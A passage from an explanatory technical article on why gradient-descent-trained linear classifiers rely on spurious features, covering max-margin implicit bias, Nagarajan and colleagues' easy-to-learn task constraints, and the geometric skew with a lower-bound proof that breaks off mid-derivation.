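# Why gradient-trained linear classifiers rely on spurious features: geometric and statistical skews

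## Spurious features, margins and what gradient descent converges to

A classifier assigns a label to an input, and its training data usually contain several features that predict the label. An invariant feature, such as the shape of an animal in a photograph, has the same relation to the label in every setting. A spurious feature, such as the ground the animal stands on, is correlated with the label in the training data but not reliably at test time. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a classifier's weights step by step to reduce its errors, often produces classifiers that rely on spurious features, even when an invariant feature would be enough to predict the label. This happens even with linear classifiers, which are simple enough to prove results about.

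The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. At test time the backgrounds are swapped, so a classifier that relies on the background mislabels the animals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to explain what makes a correlation spurious. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link is spurious.

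Similar failures occur with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for cows on a beach. In their main experiment, which used images from automatic wildlife cameras, the classifier's error rose from 19% at locations seen in training to 41% at new ones. Lighting and the mix of animals also differ between locations, so the background may not explain the whole gap.

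### The basic terms, on a hundred photographs

Nagarajan's talk slides, *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, illustrate the cow and camel task with 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and two numbers represent each photograph. The invariant feature $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The spurious feature $x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is $+B$ for grass and $-B$ for sand, where $B$ is the size of the spurious feature, here 1.

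The **majority group** is the 90 training photographs whose ground agrees with the label, and the **minority group** is the 10 whose ground disagrees. The share of training points in the majority group is $p$, which is 0.9 here. At $p = 0.5$, the ground carries no information about the animal.

A **linear classifier** multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$h(x) = w_{\mathrm{inv}}\,x_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{sp}}\,x_{\mathrm{sp}},$$

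sometimes with a constant $b$ added. A positive output means "cow" and a negative one "camel". The **margin** of a training point is its label times the output, $y\,h(x)$, which is positive exactly when the classifier gets the point right. Two choices of weights, written as $(w_{\mathrm{inv}}, w_{\mathrm{sp}})$, give these margins:

| Photographs | Count | Group | Margin with weights (2, 1) | Margin with weights (1, 2) |
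|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 45 | majority | 3 | 3 |
| Camels on sand | 45 | majority | 3 | 3 |
| Cows on sand | 5 | minority | 1 | −1 |
| Camels on grass | 5 | minority | 1 | −1 |

A dataset is **linearly separable** if some choice of weights gives every training point a positive margin. The hundred photographs are separable because the weights (2, 1) do this. Adding one photograph of a cow-shaped camel on grass would make the dataset inseparable, because it would have the same features as a cow on grass, and no weights can give the same input two labels.

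The weights (2, 1) classify every training photograph correctly but still rely on the ground. A cow photographed from an odd angle might have a shape value of 0.4 instead of 1. On grass the output is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so the classifier correctly labels it a cow, but on sand the output is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not rule out spurious reliance, which is why we track the spurious weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ relative to the other weights.

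**Worst-group accuracy** is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. With the weights (1, 2), the average accuracy on the hundred photographs is 90% and the worst-group accuracy is 0%. A rule that used only the ground would score the same. In general, a rule that uses only the spurious feature has an average accuracy equal to the majority share and a worst-group accuracy of zero. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes this for its own task.

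Trained networks show a milder version of this gap. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. The worst-group figure depends on the training recipe, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports 72.6% for the same kind of training, with the same 97.3% average. The network of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every group in the training set perfectly, so its low worst-group accuracy did not come from a failure to fit the rare birds. This makes it close to the separable case, where many classifiers fit the training data perfectly.

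Training reduces a loss. For a point with margin $m$, the **exponential loss** is $e^{-m}$ and the **logistic loss** is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. At margin 3 they are 0.050 and 0.049, at margin 1 they are 0.37 and 0.31, and at margin −1 they are 2.72 and 1.31. The two losses are nearly equal when a point is well on the right side of the boundary, which is why many results about late training hold for both.

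**Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) means choosing the weights with the lowest average loss over the whole training set, regardless of group. On the hundred photographs, the average exponential loss is 0.082 for the weights (2, 1) and 0.317 for (1, 2), so of these two ERM selects (2, 1). Gradient descent is the usual way to carry out ERM. It repeatedly computes how the average loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

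### The limit of training on separable data

On separable data, no weights minimize the loss. Once every margin is positive, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss. For example, doubling the weights from (2, 1) to (4, 2) lowers the average exponential loss from 0.082 to 0.016, and no finite weights bring it to zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights for as long as it runs. Predictions depend only on the sign of the output, which stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number, so only the direction in which the weights grow affects the predictions.

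Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction. They proved that after $t$ steps the weight vector is

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\,\ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\ln \ln t$ for the exceptions. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the **max-margin classifier**, the linear classifier of least Euclidean norm that gives every training point a margin of at least 1:

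$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \|\mathbf{w}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, at a distance of $1/\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|$. These points, which have a margin of exactly 1, are called the support vectors.

Soudry and colleagues checked the theorem on a dataset whose max-margin classifier they knew in advance. It has two positive points at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), two negative points at (-0.5, -1.5) and (-1.5, -0.5), and twelve other points that are not on the margin. The weights (2, 0) have a norm of 2 and give the first four points margins of at least 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) also do this with a norm of 0.71, which is the smallest possible, so they define the max-margin classifier. Gradient descent started at the origin and turned towards the direction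 of these weights.

The theorem requires a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and a fixed step size small enough to keep the descent stable. The starting weights do not affect the limit. If the classifier has a constant term $b$, gradient descent updates it like any other weight, so the limit minimises $\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 + b^2$.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved the same limit in parallel, with a somewhat weaker rate, and also covered non-separable data. On such data, the weights converge to a finite optimum in the directions where the classes overlap, and grow without bound only in directions where the data can still be separated. If the classes overlap in every direction, the weights stop growing and the max-margin classifier does not determine the limit.

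Changing the loss or optimiser can change which classifier training converges to. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with heavier, polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin classifier. For Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, the limit depends on a small stability constant in the update rule. According to the literature review in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam with a fixed positive constant has the same Euclidean limit as gradient descent, while Adam without the constant maximises a margin defined by another norm.

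Logistic regression with an explicit penalty on the squared weights also approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted on top of a pretrained network's features, are often trained either this way or by gradient descent without a penalty.

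### Why the approach is slow

Under the exponential loss, each training point pulls the weights towards classifying it better, with strength $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the point's margin. Early in training, all margins are close to zero and the points pull about equally, so the update depends mainly on how many points favour each direction. Later the margins spread out, and the points with the smallest margins dominate the update.

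With weights (2, 1) in the hundred-photograph example, the 90 majority photographs have margin 3 and a combined pull of 90 × 0.050 = 4.5, and the 10 minority photographs have margin 1 and a combined pull of 10 × 0.37 = 3.7. Making the weights five times as long in the same direction, (10, 5), raises the margins to 15 and 5. The minority's combined pull is then about 2,400 times the majority's, although the minority has a ninth as many photographs. In the limit, as the weights grow, only the support vectors' pulls matter, and a weight vector built from those pulls alone satisfies the conditions that define the max-margin classifier.

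But by then every pull is weak. The smallest margin, $m$, grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, so after training for time $t$ it is about $\ln t$ plus a constant. Doubling the training time therefore adds only about 0.69 to the smallest margin, whether from 100 steps to 200 or from a million to two million.

The slow rate follows from the formula for $\mathbf{w}(t)$. The part along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ grows like $\ln t$ while the remainder stays roughly constant, so the error in direction shrinks like the remainder divided by $\ln t$. Soudry and colleagues showed that when the support vectors span the data, the remainder typically converges to a fixed vector determined by the dataset and the step size. They also constructed a dataset on which the $1/\ln t$ rate is exact, so no faster rate holds in general.

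The value of $1/\ln t$ is 0.14 after a thousand steps, half of that after a million, and a quarter of that after a trillion. The training loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so it shrinks a thousandfold between the thousandth step and the millionth. An engineer watching the loss would therefore conclude that training had finished long before the direction had settled. In Ji and Telgarsky's bound, the squared error in direction also scales with one over the square of the largest achievable margin, so the direction can take far longer to settle when the classes lie close together.

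Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network, which their linear theorem does not cover. They trained it without regularisation on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, using stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of the data. The learning rate was constant, and momentum carried part of each step over into the next. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images was still falling slowly, from 9.1% at epoch 400 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000.

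*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that the weights partially align with the max-margin direction early in training, and its simulations show their direction levelling off well before their norm does. The guarantee is loose. With inputs scaled to length at most 1 and a largest achievable margin of 0.1, the guaranteed cosine between the two directions is about 0.31 for favourable datasets, an angle of about 72 degrees, which is wide enough to allow a substantial weight on a spurious feature.

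### Two questions

Even after very long training, the classifier can thus differ from its limit in how much it relies on the spurious feature. On the hundred photographs, the weights (2, 1) give an average exponential loss of 0.082, while (2.24, 0), which has the same norm but puts no weight on the ground, gives 0.107. Relying on the ground therefore lowers the loss at this norm. If both vectors are made five times as long, the order reverses, and the second has a loss about 48 times lower than the first. Which classifier fits better depends on the norm of the weights, which grows only as fast as $\ln t$.

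A linear classifier can therefore rely on a spurious feature for two reasons, and both can apply to the same data. First, the max-margin classifier for the training data may itself put weight on the spurious feature. Longer training will not help in this case, since it only brings the weights closer to that classifier. Second, training may stop before the weights get near the max-margin classifier, in which case the trained classifier may rely on the spurious feature even if the max-margin classifier does not.

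Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur posed the problem in this form in October 2020 in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, which they presented at ICLR in 2021. They considered only tasks that meet five constraints, under which a classifier does not need the spurious feature. They traced the classifier's reliance on that feature to a geometric skew in the training data in the limit of infinite training time, and to a statistical skew at finite time.

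## Building a task in which the classifier has no need of the spurious feature

When Nagarajan and colleagues studied the problem in 2020, there were two common explanations for why classifiers rely on spurious features. One was that the invariant feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds information about the label. The other was that the spurious feature is simpler, so the classifier learns it first. Neither explanation fits the cow and camel photographs, where the animal's shape always determines the label and a linear classifier can use it as easily as the background.

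### When the invariant feature is noisy

Suppose the invariant feature is the label plus Gaussian noise, $x_{\mathrm{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}^2)$, and in the training data the spurious feature is $x_{\mathrm{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}^2)$, with independent noise. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid x)}{P(y=-1 \mid x)} = \frac{2\,x_{\mathrm{inv}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}^2} + \frac{2\,x_{\mathrm{sp}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}}^2}.$$

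The most accurate classifier therefore weights each feature in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. (Nagarajan and colleagues write $1/\sigma$ for this example, which is a mistake, but their argument does not depend on it.) As long as both features are noisy, the most accurate classifier uses both.

For example, let $\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{sp}} = 2$, so the invariant feature gets four times the weight of the spurious one. The invariant feature alone gives an accuracy of 84.1%, and adding the spurious feature raises this to 86.8%. If the spurious correlation reverses at test time, the accuracy of the combined classifier drops to 74.9%. Any method that maximises accuracy on the training distribution would rely on the spurious feature in this example, so the reliance isn't a defect of training.

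*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used a noisy feature of this kind to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In its model, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features are each very noisy and only slightly correlated with the label. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of ±0.03 in each lets their average predict the label more than 99% of the time. An adversary can reverse that average by shifting every weak feature by 0.06. The paper proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against this adversary. The bound is the classifier's error rate times the odds that the strong feature is right, here 1% × 95/5. If the strong feature were never wrong, the odds would be infinite and the bound would not limit accuracy at all.

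*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analysed a linear model with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and many uninformative ones. It traced errors on minority groups to group proportions and the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious correlation. Its invariant feature is also noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a more recent version of the argument. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve performance when the test data come from the training distribution.

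In their talk slides, Nagarajan and colleagues call this the de facto framework for spurious correlations and list algorithms, guarantees and synthetic datasets that other researchers have built on it. Under this framework, a classifier should stop relying on the spurious feature once the invariant feature is noiseless. In the Gaussian example, reducing $\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}$ to 0.1 makes the ratio of the invariant weight to the spurious weight 100 to 0.25, and as $\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}$ goes to zero the best classifier ignores the spurious feature. Yet deep networks still use spurious features in tasks where the invariant feature determines the label.

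### When the spurious feature is simpler

The other explanation does allow a perfectly predictive invariant feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. A "slab" feature, along which the two classes alternate in separate bands, needs one piece fewer than it has bands.

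Shah and colleagues studied a dataset with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate, and other coordinates that are pure noise. Either of the first two is enough to predict the label, and a large-margin network would weight them equally. They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by mini-batch gradient descent, instead relies almost entirely on the linear coordinate. Its weights on that coordinate become roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the three-band coordinate, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and the three-band weights barely change from their starting values.

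Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their outputs. The photographs could also be used to tell the classes apart, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

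Networks can rely on a spurious feature in this way even when other features are more accurate. In another dataset, the linear coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of many seven-band coordinates predicted it perfectly. The networks relied only on the linear coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later rigorously defined this simplicity bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

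In all of these experiments, the neglected feature is harder to use than the preferred one. A linear classifier cannot use a banded feature, so simplicity in this sense cannot explain why it prefers one linear feature to another. Shah and colleagues set linear models aside. They concluded that the linear setting could not capture the failures of real networks, because the max-margin classifier is robust to small perturbations.

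That leaves out the case where the invariant feature is linear and perfectly predictive, while the spurious feature is only imperfectly predictive. It seems a linear classifier should not need the spurious feature in this case.

### Five constraints that make a task easy

Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of such tasks. They started from a set of possible settings, each with its own distribution of inputs and labels, and considered the classifier $h^*$ whose error in its worst setting is as low as possible. The invariant features are the ones $h^*$ uses, and the rest are spurious. They judged classifiers by the worst setting because common benchmarks have only three or four training settings, too few to represent a wider population. An **easy-to-learn task** meets five constraints:

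1. The invariant features predict the label perfectly, so $h^*$ makes no errors in any setting.
2. The invariant features have the same distribution in every setting.
3. Among inputs with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant features.
4. The spurious feature is a single number, which takes only the values $+B$ and $-B$ in training.
5. The input lists the invariant and spurious features separately, $\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{inv}}, x_{\mathrm{sp}})$, rather than mixing them.

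Each constraint rules out one cause of classifier failure that Nagarajan and colleagues considered less fundamental. The first rules out a noisy invariant feature. For each of the other four, they gave a small example of what goes wrong without it.

Without constraint 2, the test inputs can be harder than the training inputs. Suppose the true rule is that the label is positive when $x_{\mathrm{inv}} \ge -0.5$, and the training points lie at $x_{\mathrm{inv}} = 2y$ and $3y$. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. If the test points lie at $-0.5 + 0.1y$, every positive one is at −0.4, and the classifier gets it wrong for a reason unrelated to the spurious feature.

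Constraint 3 matters because a fixed relation between the two features can make the spurious one useful, even if it says nothing about the label by itself. In the example of Nagarajan and colleagues, $x_{\mathrm{inv}} + x_{\mathrm{sp}} = y$ throughout the training data. Take four points that satisfy this:

| Label | $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | $x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ | Margin with weights (5, 0) | Margin with weights (1, 1) |
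|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

If the four points are equally common, the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label. The invariant feature always has the same sign as the label, but a classifier that uses it alone needs a weight of 5. The weights (1, 1) have a norm of only 1.41, and they are the max-margin solution. Once the relation breaks at test time, this classifier outputs −0.6 for a positive point at (0.2, −0.8) and so misclassifies it.

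Constraint 4 prevents many weak spurious features from adding up to a strong one, as they do in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose there are 10,000 spurious coordinates, each equal to the label with probability 0.6 and to its opposite otherwise, and one invariant coordinate that always equals the label. For any input, about 6,000 spurious coordinates agree with the label and 4,000 disagree, so their sum almost certainly has the right sign for every point in a training set of a thousand. The sum then acts as a single spurious feature with no minority group. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the max-margin classifier relies on it. In this example, the norm of the spurious weights is at least ten times the invariant weight.

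Constraint 5 keeps the spurious feature from hiding inside a useful one. Suppose $x_{\mathrm{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\mathrm{sp}} = \pm 0.5$, but the classifier receives the pair $(x_{\mathrm{inv}},\; x_{\mathrm{inv}} + x_{\mathrm{sp}})$. Both coordinates have the same sign as the label at every training point, so using both of them gives a larger margin than using one. The max-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4), and multiplying out gives

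$$0.8\,x_{\mathrm{inv}} + 0.4\,(x_{\mathrm{inv}} + x_{\mathrm{sp}}) = 1.2\,x_{\mathrm{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\mathrm{sp}}.$$

Reversing the correlation at the training scale causes no errors, because the spurious feature's contribution, 0.4 × 0.5, is too small to change the sign of the output. The classifier fails if the spurious feature grows in magnitude at test time, and it mislabels a positive point once $x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ drops below −3. Constraint 4 allows this test because it restricts the spurious feature to two values during training but not at test time.

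Real data may not meet these constraints. For instance, the shapes of cows and camels may differ between countries, which would violate constraint 2. Nagarajan and colleagues raised this objection and replied that unstable invariant features only make it easier for the classifier to fail. They discussed only constraint 2, but their examples suggest that the same reply applies to the others, since dropping any one of the five makes some failure easy to construct.

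The reply is enough for their main purpose. If a classifier relies on the spurious feature even in an easy-to-learn task, then that reliance doesn't require noise, mixing or the other complications. But the causes found in easy tasks may not explain most failures in hard ones. For *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset and removed every source of spurious correlation between interpretable factors that they could think of. Their classifiers still did worse on new distributions than on the training distribution, so at least part of that gap seems to have another cause.

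### Four points on which the max-margin classifier succeeds

In the simplest easy-to-learn task, $x_{\mathrm{inv}} = y$, and $x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise, so every input is one of the four points in $\{-1,+1\} \times \{-B,+B\}$. The hundred photographs of the previous section are a sample from this task with $p = 0.9$ and $B = 1$.

For a classifier $w_{\mathrm{inv}} x_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{sp}} x_{\mathrm{sp}} + b$, a margin of at least 1 on every point requires

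$$
\begin{aligned}
w_{\mathrm{inv}} + B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} + y\,b &\ge 1 \quad \text{(majority)},\\
w_{\mathrm{inv}} - B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} + y\,b &\ge 1 \quad \text{(minority)},
\end{aligned}
$$

for both $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Adding the four inequalities cancels $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ and $b$ and leaves $w_{\mathrm{inv}} \ge 1$. No solution can therefore have a norm below 1. The weights (1, 0) with $b = 0$ satisfy all four inequalities and have a norm of exactly 1, and any weight on the spurious feature would add to that. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the spurious feature zero weight.

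The share $p$ does not appear in this calculation because the max-margin problem depends on which points occur, not on how often. The result therefore holds for every $p$ below 1, provided that the training sample contains at least one minority point. If the only minority photograph is a cow on sand, adding its inequality to the one for camels on sand again gives $w_{\mathrm{inv}} \ge 1$. The result also holds for any size of the spurious feature, so the max-margin classifier would not use it even at $B = 100$.

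At $p = 1$ the minority inequalities disappear and the solution changes abruptly. The only remaining requirement is $w_{\mathrm{inv}} + B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} \ge 1$ (with $b = 0$, by symmetry), and the smallest weights that meet it are $(w_{\mathrm{inv}}, w_{\mathrm{sp}}) = (1, B)/(1 + B^2)$. With $B = 1$ both weights are 0.5, so the classifier relies equally on shape and background. Adding one photograph of a cow on sand to a million others would reduce the spurious weight from 0.5 to 0, at least in the limit of infinite training.

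The max-margin classifier ignores the background completely, even though the four points seem to contain everything that matters in the cow and camel task, including a strong spurious correlation. This makes it harder to explain why classifiers rely on spurious features.

### Handwritten digits on which it fails

Nagarajan and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in an easy-to-learn task made from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. A linear classifier on the raw pixels cannot separate these classes perfectly, so they first expanded each image into 50,000 random features,

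$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{inv}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\,\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{raw}}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{raw}}$ holds the 784 pixel values, $W$ is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Nobody trains $W$, so the classifier remains linear in its inputs. Their training sets had at most 6,400 images, and with so many more features than images the two classes become linearly separable.

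They then appended the spurious feature to each input as one more number, either +100 or −100. Its magnitude is about a tenth of the length of the vector $\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{inv}}$, but still large next to any single random feature, since a vector of length 1,000 with 50,000 entries has a root-mean-square entry of about 4.5.

The construction closely follows the five constraints. The digit determines the class, and the images come from the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes two values, has its own coordinate, and depends on the class but not on the particular image within that class.

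In training, the spurious feature agreed with the label on a share $p$ of the images. At test time it disagreed on every image, as it does in the training minority. Nagarajan and colleagues trained max-margin classifiers at values of $p$ from 0.5 to 1 and found that test accuracy fell as $p$ rose. On the four points, by contrast, the max-margin classifier would classify every such test input correctly at any $p$ below 1. The result on the digits is also evidence against the view of Shah and colleagues that linear models are too robust to show this kind of failure.

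The same thing happened with CIFAR10 photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues used only the first two of the ten classes, because random features gave poor accuracy even on ordinary test images when they split the ten classes into two groups of five. Their published code covers only a separate set of experiments on a real-world dataset, so anyone who wants to repeat the digit experiment will have to rebuild it from the written description.

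The four points give a different result from the digits because their invariant feature does not vary within a class. Every cow has the shape value +1 and every camel −1, so weights that separate the ten minority photographs by shape also separate the other ninety without a larger norm. Real images of the same class differ from one another, and the norm needed to separate them by their invariant features grows with the number of images. Training time cannot explain the difference, because both results concern the max-margin classifier itself. The spurious feature cannot explain it either, because it is two-valued and imperfect in both tasks.

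A small change to the hundred photographs brings the failure back. Suppose one of the cows on grass stands at an odd angle and has a shape value of 0.5, and one of the camels on sand has −0.5. Such photographs are more likely to occur among the ninety in the majority group than among the ten in the minority. Separating all hundred by shape alone now requires the weights (2, 0), while (1, 0) is still enough for the minority group alone. The max-margin classifier has weights (4/3, 1/3), with a norm of 1.37 instead of 2, and uses the background to make up the margin on the two odd photographs.

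## Measuring the geometric skew and predicting its effect

The norm needed to separate the hundred photographs by shape rose from 1 to 2 because of the two animals at odd angles, while the norm needed for the minority group alone was still 1. Nagarajan and colleagues call it a **geometric skew** when separating all the data with the invariant features takes a much larger norm than separating the minority group alone.

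To measure the skew on a training set $S$:

1. Split $S$ into the majority group $S_{\mathrm{maj}}$ and the minority group $S_{\mathrm{min}}$.
2. Delete the spurious feature from every input.
3. Fit a max-margin classifier to the minority group alone, and call its weight vector $\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$.
4. Fit another to all the data, and call its weight vector $\mathbf{v}(S)$.
5. Take the ratio of the two norms, $\kappa = \|\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})\| / \|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$.

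The ratio cannot exceed 1, because $\mathbf{v}(S)$ also separates the minority group. A ratio of 1 means no skew, and a ratio near 0 means severe skew. For the hundred photographs, $\kappa$ is 1 without the two odd angles and 0.5 with them.

The norm of a max-margin classifier is one over the distance from its boundary to the nearest point, so $\kappa$ is also a ratio of distances. In their talk slides, Nagarajan and colleagues call this distance the "invariant margin" and describe the skew as how much it shrinks when the training set grows.

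Both fits require data that the invariant features can separate, because otherwise $\mathbf{v}(S)$ does not exist. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the constant $b$ out of the norm, whereas the limit of gradient descent includes it. The bounds below hold either way, as long as every norm follows the same convention. The second step requires deleting the spurious feature, which is easy for an appended number but hard for the grass in a photograph. Nagarajan and colleagues remarked that the field had no datasets whose spurious features were both natural and easy to quantify in this way.

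### How the norm grows with the number of points

In an easy-to-learn task, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant features within each class. If the classes are balanced, the minority group is then a smaller random sample of the same images, and $\kappa$ depends on how fast the norm grows with sample size.

Adding a point can never lower the norm, because the classifier must meet every old requirement and one more. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much the norm rises on the same random features of MNIST and two-class CIFAR10 on which the max-margin classifier had failed. On both datasets, it grew with the number of images. They plotted this growth without fitting a rate, and offered no explanation except that they suspected larger samples contain rarer and harder images. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, proved a related result for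 the least-norm classifier whose outputs equal the labels exactly. Other things being equal, the worse the old classifier predicted a new point, the more adding that point raises the norm.

Other linear models show similar growth. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied kernel classifiers, which are linear in a fixed and often infinite set of features. In one of their datasets, only the first of 50 coordinates carried information. Its mean was 0 in one class and 10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. With correct labels, a classifier of small norm fitted the data. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, and the norm increased quickly with the number of points. Adding 1% label noise to MNIST also raised the norm significantly.

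Label errors can therefore distort a measurement of $\kappa$, and they affect the two groups unevenly because the label also determines the group. A cow on grass labeled "camel" counts as a minority point. With 1,000 photographs and $p = 0.9$, flipping 1% of the labels in each group moves nine photographs from the majority to the minority and one the other way. The minority then has 108 photographs, nine of them mislabeled, while the majority has only one mislabeled photograph among 892. This makes the minority harder to separate by shape, which probably pushes $\kappa$ towards 1. A ratio near 1 on noisy data is therefore weak evidence that the clean data have no skew.

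### The lower bound

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier must rely on the spurious feature when $\kappa$ is small. They bound the product $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$, the amount the spurious feature adds to the margin of a majority point and subtracts from that of a minority point.

The proof starts by building a classifier that uses the spurious feature and has a small norm. Let $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$ be the shortest weight vector on the invariant features that gives every minority point a margin of at least 1 and every majority point a margin of at least 0. It is at least as long as $\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$, because it must also keep the majority points off the wrong side of the boundary. On the MNIST and CIFAR10 features the two norms were nearly equal. Double this vector, along with its constant, and give the spurious feature a weight of $1/B$:

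| Group | Margin from the invariant features | Margin from the spurious feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | at least 2 | −1 | at least 1 |
| Majority | at least 0 | +1 | at least 1 |

The new classifier gives every training point a margin of at least 1. The max-margin classifier $\mathbf{w}$ has the smallest norm of all classifiers that do this, so

$$\|\mathbf{w}\| \le \sqrt{4\,\|\tilde{\mathbf{v}}(S_{\mathrm{min}})\|^2 + \frac{1}{B^2}}.$$

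Sagawa and colleagues used a similar comparison in their analysis of overparameterised models. Their classifier also uses the spurious feature to classify the majority, but it gives the invariant feature no weight and memorises each minority point through the uninformative coordinates. Nagarajan and colleagues' construction does not need these coordinates.

The next step bounds the same norm from below. If $B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$ is at least 1, the classifier already relies heavily on the spurious feature and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the spurious feature contributes at most $B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$ to any point's margin, and the invariant features must supply the remaining $1 - B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$ on every point in $S$. The shortest invariant vector that gives all the data a margin of 1 is $\mathbf{v}(S)$, so a margin of $1 - B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$ costs at least that fraction of its norm:

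$$\|\mathbf{w}\| \ge (1 - B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|)\,\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|.$$

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$ gives

$$B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}| \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa^2 + c^2}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2B\,\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|},$$

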